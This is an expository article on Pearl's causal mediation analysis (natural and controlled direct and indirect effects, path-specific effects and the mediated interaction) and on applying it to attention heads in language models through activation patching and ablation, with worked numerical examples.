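# Causal mediation analysis of attention: Pearl's direct and indirect effects applied to neural networks

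## What does it mean for an attention head to be a mediator?

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator. Researchers developed it to answer questions about people. For instance, a drug may affect a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches that they treat with aspirin, which itself affects the disease. In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined direct and indirect effects in a way that also holds for nonlinear systems, and since 2020 researchers have applied his definitions to language models. Here the cause is a change to the input text, the outcome is the model's prediction, and the mediator is an internal part of the model, often an attention head.

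A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In an example from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), the prompt "The nurse said that" led the model to give "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 31.5% and 2.4%, raising the ratio of "he" to "she" from about 0.14 to about 13.1. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the swapped word caused the shift. But GPT-2 small, one of the models in the study, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and these probabilities don't show which of them, if any in particular, carried the change from the noun to the prediction.

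### Variables, functions and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables, a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes, and unobserved factors that stand for whatever the model leaves out. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, uses the example of a student. Let $X$ be the educational programme the student attends, $M$ the amount of homework the student does, and $Y$ the exam score:

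$$x = f_X(u_X), \qquad m = f_M(x, u_M), \qquad y = f_Y(x, m, u_Y).$$

The functions can have any shape. The $u$ terms include factors such as motivation, intelligence and conditions at home. Together they describe everything that distinguishes one student from another, which is why Pearl calls the full set a "unit". Homework is a mediator because the programme affects homework, which in turn affects the score. The programme can also affect the score by other routes, such as better teaching.

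Setting a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the programme is optional and motivated students tend to sign up. Participants will then do more homework than non-participants even if the programme has no effect on homework. An experimenter can remove the link between motivation and participation by assigning students at random, which replaces the function $f_X$ and leaves $f_M$ and $f_Y$ unchanged. Pearl writes $do(X = x)$ for an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$. The average homework when everyone must attend, $E[M \mid do(X=1)]$, therefore differs in meaning from the average among those who choose to attend, $E[M \mid X=1]$.

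Intervening on a single unit, here one student, gives counterfactuals. $M(x)$ is the homework the student would do if the programme were set to $x$. $Y(x, m)$ is the score the same student would get if the programme were set to $x$ and the homework to $m$, with all unobserved factors unchanged. Substituting the first into the second gives $Y(x, M(x^*))$, the score the student would get in the new programme $x$ with the amount of homework they would have done in the reference programme $x^*$.

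Mediation analysis depends on this nested quantity, which nobody can observe directly in people. A researcher would have to record how much homework a student does in the old programme, then go back in time and run the new programme while holding the student to that amount. As Pearl points out, we cannot rerun history. Researchers who study people also do not know the functions. They have only samples of $x$, $m$ and $y$, and need assumptions to estimate the effects from them.

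### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Each position in the text has its own running sum of vectors, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer adds its output to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream does no processing of its own and that each layer affects later layers only through it.

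In each layer, several attention heads first work in parallel, each adding its output to the stream. A feed-forward layer then takes the updated vector at each position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

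The head needs a formula. Write $r_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ (a row vector) as it enters the layer. Leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors first, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the computation in a form equivalent to this:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left( \frac{(r_i W_Q)\cdot(r_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}} \right), \qquad o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, r_j W_V\Big) W_O .$$

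The vector $r_i W_Q$ is the query of position $i$, and $r_j W_K$ is the key of position $j$. Their dot product, divided by the square root of their dimension $d$, is a score for the pair. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors $r_j W_V$ of the current and earlier positions. The output matrix $W_O$ maps that average to a vector $o_i$ with the same dimension as the residual stream, and the network adds $o_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The four matrices are fixed after training, but the network computes new weights $a_{ij}$ for each text.

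With only two positions and scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12, so the head's output would come mostly from the first position. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it passes on.

In the nurse example, the changed word is the second in the prompt, but the model makes its prediction at the fourth, "that", whose embedding is the same in both versions. Feed-forward layers work within a single position, so only attention heads can carry the difference between positions, although feed-forward layers may rework it before or after. All the heads together therefore carry the whole effect, but it is still an open question how much any one of them carries.

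Each component adds its own term to the residual stream, but that term alone doesn't show the component's full effect on the output. Each later head and feed-forward layer takes the stream as input and passes it through a nonlinear function, so what one head adds can change what many later components add.

### The forward pass as a causal model

A forward pass, which is one run of a text through the network, has the form of a structural causal model. The input text is $X$. Each head's output and each feed-forward layer's output is a variable, with a function that computes it from earlier variables. $Y$ is a number computed from the logits. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, meaning that the graph fully accounts for how an input becomes an output. Once the text is given, no hidden factors can vary, so the same prompt produces the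 same logits. Randomness enters only if one then samples a word from the probabilities. For this reason, the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) does not use probability. The sentence serves as Pearl's "unit", here "The … said that", in which a researcher can put either noun.

Anyone with access to the weights knows all the network's functions and can stop a forward pass at any point, overwrite a value and let the rest continue. Researchers can therefore observe nested counterfactuals in a network, which they can't do in people. Vig and colleagues point out that this avoids what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that no one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Researchers can run the same prompt through the network as often as they like, with and without a change.

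In this setting, an attention head is a mediator if changing the input changes the head's value and changing the head's value changes the output. The head is never the only path from input to output, because the residual stream bypasses it and other heads operate in parallel. A "direct" effect with respect to one head is therefore an effect along any path that avoids that head, even though such a path may well pass through dozens of others.

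For some years, researchers treated maps of attention weights as explanations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount why this fell out of favor. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that drastically different attention weights could leave a prediction unchanged, and Michel and colleagues showed that some heads with high average weights could be removed with negligible loss of performance. Reading a weight is an observation in Pearl's sense, so it can suggest where to intervene but cannot show what would have happened had the weight been different.

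### Choosing the outcome: logit difference

Before intervening, one has to choose the number $Y$. A common choice is the logit difference, usually the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In the nurse case neither pronoun is correct, and the natural choice is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she".

The softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, so the logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For the ratios in the example, the logit difference is about −1.98 with "nurse" and +2.57 with "man", a change of 4.55.

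Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference because each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and up to normalisation this raises or lowers the logit difference by some amount. By contrast, they estimate that adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both answers' logits together, such as a component that only makes a pronoun more likely.

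### Activation patching, run by run

Activation patching runs the network on one input while replacing an internal value with its value from another input. Let $x^*$ be the prompt with "nurse", $x$ the prompt with "man", and $M$ the output of one head. Full information about the head's role as a mediator requires two ordinary runs, one on each prompt, and two patched runs, one on each prompt with $M$ set to its value from the other.

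| Run | Prompt | Head's output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, reference input | "The nurse said that" | its own, $M(x^*)$ | $Y(x^*) \approx -1.98$ |
| Plain, changed input | "The man said that" | its own, $M(x)$ | $Y(x) \approx 2.57$ |
| Mixed, reference input | "The nurse said that" | copied from the "man" run | $Y(x^*, M(x))$ |
| Mixed, changed input | "The man said that" | copied from the "nurse" run | $Y(x, M(x^*))$ |

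During the plain runs, the researcher saves the head's output at every position of interest. In a mixed run, the network computes everything as usual up to that head, the researcher replaces the head's output with the saved one, and the network recomputes every later component that depends on it. Earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer keep their values from the prompt being run. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. In their experiments with professions, Vig and colleagues used only professions that the model treats as a single token.

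The two mixed outcomes are the nested counterfactuals that we could not observe for the student. Pearl's natural indirect effect compares the mixed "nurse" run with the plain "nurse" run, and his natural direct effect compares the mixed "man" run with the same plain run. The plain runs can be reused for every head, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 290 forward passes per pair of prompts.

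Many experiments use only three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard method: a clean run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", a corrupted run on "The Colosseum is in", and a patched run on the corrupted prompt with one component restored to its clean value. If the answer moves back towards "Paris", the component mattered. They divide the patch's change in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. On that scale, a head that moved the nurse prompt's logit difference from −1.98 to −1.52 would score about 0.10.

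Researchers use the same design for models that take images. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) compares a run on a picture containing an object, a run on the same picture with the object removed, and a run on the edited picture with one head's activations copied from the first run.

A three-run experiment leaves out one of the two mixed runs, which test different things. Patching a clean value into a corrupted run ("restoring" or "denoising") tests whether that value is enough to bring the behaviour back. Patching a corrupted value into a clean run ("corrupting" or "noising") tests whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric and that a component can pass one but fail the other. The choice of which prompt is the reference input is separate from the labels "clean" and "corrupted".

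### Ablation

Ablation is an older and cruder intervention that replaces a component's value with an uninformative one. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset. In the notation above, the result is $Y(x, m_0)$, where $m_0$ does not depend on any second prompt.

Patching always measures a head's part in one particular contrast between two inputs, while ablation measures something closer to the head's general usefulness on a prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a head can impair the completion if the head is involved in any of these. Patching in the head's value from "The Louvre is in" changes only what depends on the landmark, and patching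 from an Italian version changes what depends on the language.

Recent work often uses both ablation and patching. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M, a small open language model, prompts containing two symbols in varying numbers and tracked the logit difference between two incorrect answers. They chose sets of heads by how much ablating the set reduced the effect of the counts, and by how well patching average outputs between count conditions reproduced it in both directions. Ablating sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect. They then ablated eight heads, selected using only symbolic yes/no prompts, in an ordinary-language task where the model had to judge which of two states more reports supported. Mean accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, against 0.8 for random sets of the same size from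 the same layers. The random sets control for the harm that removing any eight heads might do.

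## How did Pearl define direct and indirect effects?

Researchers split effects into direct and indirect parts long before 2001, but their method worked only if every relationship was a straight line. As Pearl recounts in his 2014 review, it goes back to the path analysis that Sewall Wright, a geneticist, developed in the 1920s and 1930s, and social scientists took it up from the 1960s. A researcher draws an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects and attaches a number to every arrow. For the student whose educational programme $X$ affects both homework $M$ and the exam score $Y$, this gives two equations:

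$$m = a x + u_M, \qquad y = b x + c m + u_Y.$$

Joining the programme adds $a$ hours of homework, each hour adds $c$ points to the score, and the programme adds $b$ points in other ways. Substituting the equation for $m$ into the one for $y$ gives a total effect of $b + ac$, where $b$ is the direct effect and $ac$ is the indirect effect. With $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $c = 3$, the programme raises the score by 10 points, 4 of them directly and 6 through homework.

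In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published what became the standard method for estimating these effects by regression, which fits an equation to data. The researcher first fits the score to the programme alone, and the slope gives the total effect of 10. Adding homework to the equation lowers the programme's slope to 4, which is the direct effect. The difference of 6 is the mediated effect. Multiplying separate estimates of $a$ and $c$ also gives 6. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, points out that the two results agree because of an algebraic identity, so their agreement does not show that the answer is right. The fitted slopes for any three variables satisfy this identity, even if the researcher has drawn the arrows the wrong way round.

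### When the effect depends on the mediator's level

Suppose the programme also teaches students how to study, so that an hour of homework is worth 3 points outside the programme and 4 points inside it. Leaving out the $u$ terms, let $m = 1 + 2x$ and $y = 40 + 4x + 3m + xm$. Students then do 1 hour of homework a week outside the programme and 3 hours inside it. The equation gives a score for each of the four combinations:

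| | 1 hour of homework | 3 hours of homework |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the programme | 43 | 49 |
| Inside the programme | 48 | 56 |

The total effect is 56 − 43 = 13 points. The direct effect is no longer a single number, because the programme adds 5 points if homework stays at 1 hour and 7 points if it stays at 3. Subtracting it from the total leaves either 8 or 6 points for homework. Multiplication also gives two answers, since the two extra hours are worth 6 points outside the programme and 8 inside. Using only the coefficients 4, 2 and 3 from the equations would give a direct effect of 4 and an indirect effect of 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 3 of the 13 points unaccounted for.

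Statisticians who applied the two recipes to nonlinear models got conflicting results and disagreed about which to use. Pearl argued in 2011 that both recipes are based on sensible intuitions, but about two different causal quantities, which are equal in linear models. Those quantities need to be defined without using coefficients.

### The pure direct effect

Such a definition came from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate the direct effect of an exposure, such as smoking, from the effect it has through an intermediate variable, such as blood pressure. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, restate what the 1992 paper called the "pure direct effect". Writing 1 for exposure and 0 for no exposure, it is

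$$Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0).$$

The natural direct effect is how much a person's outcome would change if they smoked but their blood pressure stayed at the level it would have been had they not smoked. For the student, it is 48 − 43 = 5 points.

Robins and Greenland argued that ordinary experiments could not measure this quantity without special assumptions. Randomising the exposure is not enough, even in a crossover trial, where each person spends one period with the exposure and one without it. Researchers can measure a person's blood pressure with and without smoking, but if the two differ, they never observe that person smoking with the blood pressure they have when not smoking.

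A more ambitious trial would randomise both the exposure and the intermediate. Robins and Greenland showed that this works if the two never interact to cause disease, but fails if they do. Suppose, for example, that a drug cures half of all patients if everyone takes aspirin with it, that nobody recovers without both, and that half of all patients already take aspirin by habit. A trial with four groups (drug or no drug, aspirin or no aspirin) would measure the cure rates, and a survey would measure how many patients habitually take aspirin. But the pure direct effect depends on whether the habitual aspirin takers are the same people whom the combination would cure. Giving everyone the drug without changing their aspirin habits would cure 50% of patients if they are, and none if the aspirin takers are exactly the other half. The trial and the survey would give the same results in both cases.

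Measuring the effect directly would mean rerunning each person's history, which is impossible, as it was for the student. According to Pearl's 2014 review, the negative result of 1992 led researchers to regard such effects as empirically empty and not study them for nine years. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl acknowledged that in his book the year before, he had found no operational meaning in the concept of an indirect effect.

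### Controlled and natural effects

The 2001 paper took over the pure direct effect under a new name, the natural direct effect, and paired it with an indirect effect of the same form. It also gave conditions for estimating both from data on people, which matter less for a network whose functions we know. For a move from the reference value $x^*$ to the changed value $x$, the definitions are:

$$
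\begin{aligned}
\text{Total effect:} \quad & TE = E[\,Y(x) - Y(x^*)\,] \\
\text{Controlled direct effect:} \quad & CDE(m) = E[\,Y(x, m) - Y(x^*, m)\,] \\
\text{Natural direct effect:} \quad & NDE = E[\,Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*)\,] \\
\text{Natural indirect effect:} \quad & NIE = E[\,Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*)\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

The $E$ stands for an average over units, such as students, patients or prompts. Without it, each formula gives the effect for one unit.

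For the controlled direct effect, the researcher sets the mediator to the same value $m$ for everyone and then changes $X$. For the natural direct effect, $X$ changes while each unit keeps the mediator value it would have had under $x^*$, which may differ from unit to unit. For the natural indirect effect, $X$ stays at $x^*$ while the mediator changes to the value it would have had under $x$. In the student example, the natural direct effect is 48 − 43 = 5 points, the natural indirect effect is 49 − 43 = 6 points, and the controlled direct effect is 5 or 7 points, depending on the homework level.

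Researchers can also measure controlled direct effects in networks. If they ablate a head by replacing its output with the same fixed value $m_0$ on both prompts, the difference between the two outcomes is the controlled direct effect at $m_0$.

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only if he gets a certain drug, perhaps because the drug gives him headaches. For him, the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it keeps his aspirin at the level he would take without the drug, which is none, and the drug alone does not cure him. The controlled direct effect when he is made to take aspirin either way is not zero, because he then recovers with the drug and stays ill without it.

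His natural indirect effect is the effect of giving him the aspirin but withholding the drug, so it is also zero if aspirin does nothing on its own. Yet the total effect is a full recovery. The direct and indirect effects therefore need not add up to the total effect. Pearl noted in 2011 that both can be zero while the total effect is not, if the cause cannot work without the mediator.

There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding the mediator constant isolates the direct effect by blocking the path through the mediator. Isolating the indirect effect in the same way would require blocking the direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$, which has no variable on it to hold constant. The natural indirect effect instead keeps $X$ at its reference value and changes only the mediator, so no change passes along the direct arrow.

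### The reversal identity

In the student example the natural direct and indirect effects add up to 11 points, 2 short of the total. They are nonetheless tied to the total by a relation that holds in every model, which Pearl proved as Theorem 3 of the 2001 paper. It involves the reverse move, from $x$ back to $x^*$. The natural indirect effect of that move leaves the input at $x$ and puts the mediator back to its value under $x^*$:

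$$NIE_{\text{rev}} = E[\,Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x)\,].$$

Subtracting it from the natural direct effect of the forward move gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
NDE - NIE_{\text{rev}} &= E[\,Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*)\,] - E[\,Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x)\,] \\
&= E[\,Y(x) - Y(x^*)\,] = TE.
\end{aligned}
$$

The nested term $Y(x, M(x^*))$ appears in both the direct effect and the reverse indirect effect, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For the student, the reverse indirect effect is 48 − 56 = −8, so the total effect is 5 − (−8) = 13. Swapping the roles of the direct and indirect effects gives $TE = NIE - NDE_{\text{rev}}$, which for the student is 6 − (49 − 56) = 13. The first identity also holds for the aspirin patient. Taking away his aspirin while he is on the drug undoes his recovery. If recovery counts as 1, his reverse indirect effect is −1, and his total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

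In a linear model, reversing the move only changes the sign of each effect. The forward effects are $NDE = b(x - x^*)$ and $NIE = ac(x - x^*)$, and the reverse indirect effect is $ac(x^* - x) = -NIE$. The identity then becomes the familiar sum

$$TE = NDE + NIE = (b + ac)(x - x^*).$$

So the old formula follows from the new definitions in the case where Wright and his successors used it. If the outcome also contains a product term $d\,xm$, as in the student example, Pearl's 2011 calculation for a one-unit change adds $ad$ to the right-hand side, which gives the missing 2 points.

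Some authors define the indirect effect as $TE - NDE$, which keeps the sum exact in every model. By the identity, this equals $-NIE_{\text{rev}}$, or 8 points for the student. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls Pearl's version the "pure" natural indirect effect and $TE - NDE$ the "total" one. In his 2014 review, Pearl objects that the total version is redundant and concerns a different direction of change from the total effect. The objection is fair as a warning about comparisons, but the quantity still has a clear meaning. It is how much of the changed outcome would be lost if the mediator went back to its reference value. The subtraction recipe was meant to compute this quantity, while the multiplication recipe was meant to compute Pearl's NIE.

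In the nurse example, the mixed "nurse" run gives Pearl's NIE. The total indirect effect is the outcome of the plain "man" run minus the outcome of the mixed "man" run. The two effects can differ for the same head and the same pair of prompts.

Such discrepancies can arise without an explicit product term. Pearl's 2011 paper takes a linear model with all three coefficients at 0.5 and passes the result through a logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The linear recipe would give a direct effect of 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.25 and a total of 0.75, whatever the starting score. With negligible noise in the mediator, Pearl's formulas give values that depend on the starting probability. From 50%, the direct effect is about 12.2 percentage points, the indirect effect 6.2 and the total 17.9, slightly less than the sum. From about 12%, they are 6.3, 2.9 and 10.3, and the total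 exceeds the sum. With only two possible answers, the softmax is this logistic function, so a network's effects could add up exactly in logits but not in probabilities.

### Switching off a path

Pearl calls controlled effects "prescriptive" and natural effects "descriptive". A prescriptive question is about what the drug would do if a doctor fixed all patients' aspirin at a certain dose, regardless of their usual habits. A descriptive question is about how much of the observed improvement comes from the drug itself, given how patients actually take aspirin.

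Descriptive questions can still guide decisions. Suppose the drug's manufacturer finds a way to stop it causing headaches and wants to know whether it will still work. Patients will then take as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug, some a lot and some none, so the manufacturer needs the average natural direct effect. A controlled effect would not answer the question, because it assumes the same aspirin dose for everybody. Setting the variable "headache" to zero would not help either, since people also get headaches for other reasons. The new formula switches off the causal path from the drug to headaches without fixing headaches or any other variable.

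Pearl's example from employment law has the same structure. In a 1996 discrimination case, a US appeals court said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". Pearl reads this as a test for a natural direct effect. Let $x^*$ be male, $x$ female, $M$ the applicant's qualifications and $Y$ the decision to hire. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them, with the men's qualifications unchanged. The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had women's qualifications and employers still treated them as men.

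A controlled direct effect is narrower. It could be measured, for instance, by giving all applications the same schooling and skills and then varying the gender. In 2011 Pearl pointed to employers who favour men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones, so that the sign of the effect depends on the level at which the mediator is held. The natural direct effect averages over these levels, weighted by how often they occur under the reference condition. Opposite biases can cancel in this average, so an employer may still discriminate even when the natural direct effect is zero.

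If a law forbids employers to ask about gender and nothing else in the application reveals it, any remaining difference in hiring between men and women must come through qualifications. Pearl suggests that a policymaker could use the natural indirect effect to predict this difference from data that predate the law. He also describes a firm whose competitor may react to its next decision. If the firm conceals the decision, the competitor can't react to it, and the result is the decision's natural direct effect. If the firm instead bluffs the competitor into believing it has made a decision it hasn't made, the result is the natural indirect effect.

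It is debatable whether switching off a path differs from fixing variables. Robins and Richardson discuss a case, along lines Pearl had proposed, in which a manufacturer removes the nicotine from cigarettes. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in smoke have no effect on blood pressure. Someone who smokes the new cigarettes then has a smoker's exposure to the other toxins and a non-smoker's blood pressure, so their risk is $Y(1, M(0))$. Removing the nicotine can be described as switching off a path, but in a more detailed model with separate variables for nicotine and the other toxins, it is an ordinary intervention that sets nicotine to 0 and the toxins to 1. Researchers could test the prediction by having a random sample of people smoke the new cigarettes. Pearl had granted in 2001 that such refined models were possible in theory, but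 found them unnatural.

Robins and Richardson then construct a harder case, in which nicotine acts on the same type of receptor in the neck, where it raises blood pressure, and in the heart, and the body also makes its own nicotine. Switching off the blood-pressure path would mean keeping cigarette nicotine away from the neck while letting the body's identical molecules through. The only intervention they can think of uses chemically tagged nicotine and a microscopic cage around the cells in the neck. Someone who believes that causal claims must refer to possible manipulations could reject the natural effect as meaningless here, while others would say we have merely failed to imagine a suitable intervention. Robins and Richardson do not take sides. The dispute matters much less for neural networks, because a researcher can pass one value of a variable to one component and a different value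 to another.

### Effects along a chosen path

The idea of switching off paths extends to models with several mediators. Pearl uses a small graph in which $X$ affects $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ affects $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ affects $Y$:

$$z = f_Z(x, u_Z), \qquad w = f_W(z, x, u_W), \qquad y = f_Y(z, w, u_Y).$$

In a transformer, $Z$ could be the output of an early attention head and $W$ the output of a later head that takes $Z$ as one of its inputs. Suppose we want the effect that travels along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$ and no other path. Holding $Z$ or $W$ constant would break the path itself, since both have to change for the effect to get through. The solution is to change the inputs of the functions. $W$ receives the new value of $Z$ but the reference value $x^*$ of $X$, and $Y$ receives the new value of $W$ but the reference value of $Z$, which is $z^* = f_Z(x^*, u_Z)$. The path-specific effect is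 therefore

$$f_Y\big(z^*,\; f_W(f_Z(x, u_Z),\, x^*,\, u_W),\; u_Y\big) - Y(x^*).$$

$Z$ thus has two values at once, a new one for $W$ and the old one for $Y$.

The general definition applies to any chosen set of arrows $g$ in the graph. For every variable, inputs along arrows in $g$ respond to the change in $X$, and all other inputs keep the values they would have had under $x^*$. The $g$-specific effect is the total effect of changing $X$ from $x^*$ to $x$ in this modified model. With a single mediator $M$, choosing only the arrow $X \to Y$ gives the natural direct effect, and choosing $X \to M \to Y$ gives the natural indirect effect.

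The effects along separate paths may not add up to the total effect. Let $z = 1 + x$, $w = z + 2x$ and $y = zw$, and change $X$ from 0 to 1. When $x = 0$, $z = 1$, $w = 1$ and $y = 1$. When $x = 1$, $z = 2$, $w = 4$ and $y = 8$, so the total effect is 7. For the path $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, $w$ is computed from the new $z = 2$ and the old $x = 0$, which gives $w = 2$. Multiplying this by the old $z = 1$ gives $y = 2$, so the path's effect is 2 − 1 = 1. The path $X \to W \to Y$ has an effect of 2, and $X \to Z \to Y$ has an effect of 1. The three effects add up to 4. The remaining 3 appears only when both $z$ and $w$ change, because $Y$ multiplies them.

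Pearl noted that data on a population cannot determine the effect along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, even if no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables. In a network, one can compute this effect with three runs. The first uses the changed input and gives a new value of $Z$. The second uses the reference input but passes the new $Z$ to $W$ alone, which gives a new value of $W$. The third uses the reference input with the new $W$, while $Z$ keeps its old value.

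## When does "the fraction mediated" mean anything?

A statement such as "this head mediates 40% of the effect" divides a mediated effect by the total effect (TE). But the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the total indirect effect (TIE, which is the total effect minus the natural direct effect, or NDE) are both mediated effects, so there are two such fractions:

$$\text{explained share} = \frac{NIE}{TE}, \qquad \text{owed share} = 1 - \frac{NDE}{TE} = \frac{TIE}{TE}.$$

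In 2014, Pearl described the NIE as the part of the effect "explained by" mediation and TE − NDE as the part "owed to" it. The explained share is the fraction of the effect that appears when only the mediator changes, so it measures whether the mediator is sufficient. The owed share is the fraction that disappears when the mediator is held fixed and everything else changes, so it measures whether the mediator is necessary. The two shares are equal in a linear model, but for the student whose score rose by 13 points, they are 6/13 = 46% and 8/13 = 62%.

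Pearl illustrates the difference with invented figures for the educational programme. The mediator is now whether a student spends more than three hours a week on homework, and the outcome is whether the student passes the exam. The programme raises the proportion of students who do that much homework from 40% to 75%. The pass rates are:

| | Up to 3 hours of homework | More than 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
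| Outside the programme | 20% | 30% |
| Inside the programme | 40% | 80% |

The programme raises the pass rate from 24% to 70%, a total effect of 46 percentage points. The natural direct effect is the average gain when students join the programme but keep their old homework habits. The 60% who do little homework gain 20 points and the other 40% gain 50 points, which averages 32. The natural indirect effect is the average gain when students stay outside the programme and only their homework changes. An extra 35% of them do more than three hours, which raises each one's chance of passing by 10 points, so the average gain is 3.5 points. The explained share is therefore 7.6% (Pearl gives 7%) and the owed share is 30.4%.

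Pearl imagines a critic who claims that the programme does little except get students to do more homework, which a school could achieve more cheaply. The explained share counts against this, since the extra homework alone would produce only 3.5 of the 46 points. But if the programme stopped encouraging homework, it would lose 14 of the 46 points. The figures fit the view Pearl attributes to the teachers, that the curriculum produces most of the gain and homework acts as a catalyst.

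### Where the gap comes from

Let $m = x$ and $y = x + 2m + 3xm$, and move $x$ from 0 to 1. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Mediator at its reference value ($m = 0$) | Mediator at its new value ($m = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference input ($x = 0$) | 0 | 2 |
| Changed input ($x = 1$) | 1 | 6 |

The NDE is 1, the NIE is 2 and the total effect is 6, so the explained share is 33% and the owed share is 83%. The remaining 3 units come from the product term, which is zero unless $x$ and $m$ are both 1. This remainder is the mediated interaction (INT), the total indirect effect minus the natural one:

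$$INT = \big[Y(x) - Y(x, M(x^*))\big] - \big[Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*)\big].$$

Changing the mediator adds 5 units when the input has already changed (the first bracket) and 2 when it hasn't (the second), and the difference is 3. Adding the three effects gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
NDE + NIE + INT = {} & \big[Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*)\big] + \big[Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*)\big] \\
& + \big[Y(x) - Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*, M(x)) + Y(x^*)\big] \\
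= {} & Y(x) - Y(x^*) = TE.
\end{aligned}
$$

Both mixed outcomes cancel for any functions, and also in averages over units. Dividing by TE shows that the owed share equals the explained share plus INT/TE. In Pearl's example, homework raises the chance of passing by 40 points inside the programme but only 10 outside it. Multiplying this 30-point difference by the 35% of students whose homework changes gives an interaction of 10.5 points, which is the gap between the explained 3.5 points and the owed 14.

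The two shares can be as far apart as 0% and 100%. Suppose the outcome is 1 only if the input and the mediator have both changed (AND), or if at least one of them has (OR):

| Rule | NDE | NIE | INT | TE | Explained share | Owed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = x + 2m + 3xm$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 33% | 83% |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The patient who recovers only with both the drug and aspirin is a case of AND. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites another from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug and the proteins it activates do not work alone. An OR would arise in a network if two heads could each supply the right answer. Copying in one head's new value would produce the answer, but restoring that head's old value would not remove it, because the other head would still supply it. A researcher who ran the first test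 could correctly calculate that the head mediates 100% of the effect, while one who ran the second could correctly calculate 0%.

### Which side gets the interaction?

VanderWeele (2013) showed in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* that what researchers often take as the indirect effect splits into a "pure" indirect effect and a mediated interaction. His pure indirect effect is Pearl's NIE, so his three parts are the NDE, NIE and INT above. Anyone who wants only two parts has to add the interaction either to the NIE, which gives the total indirect effect, or to the NDE, which gives what is often called the total direct effect.

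Epidemiologists usually count the interaction between treatment and mediator as mediated. In *Mediation Analysis*, VanderWeele (2016) calculates the "proportion mediated" by dividing the indirect effect by the total effect, and his formula for the indirect effect includes the interaction. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, which uses exercise and Parkinson disease as a case study, likewise adds the mediated interaction to the pure indirect effect before dividing. Both therefore calculate the share of the effect owed to mediation.

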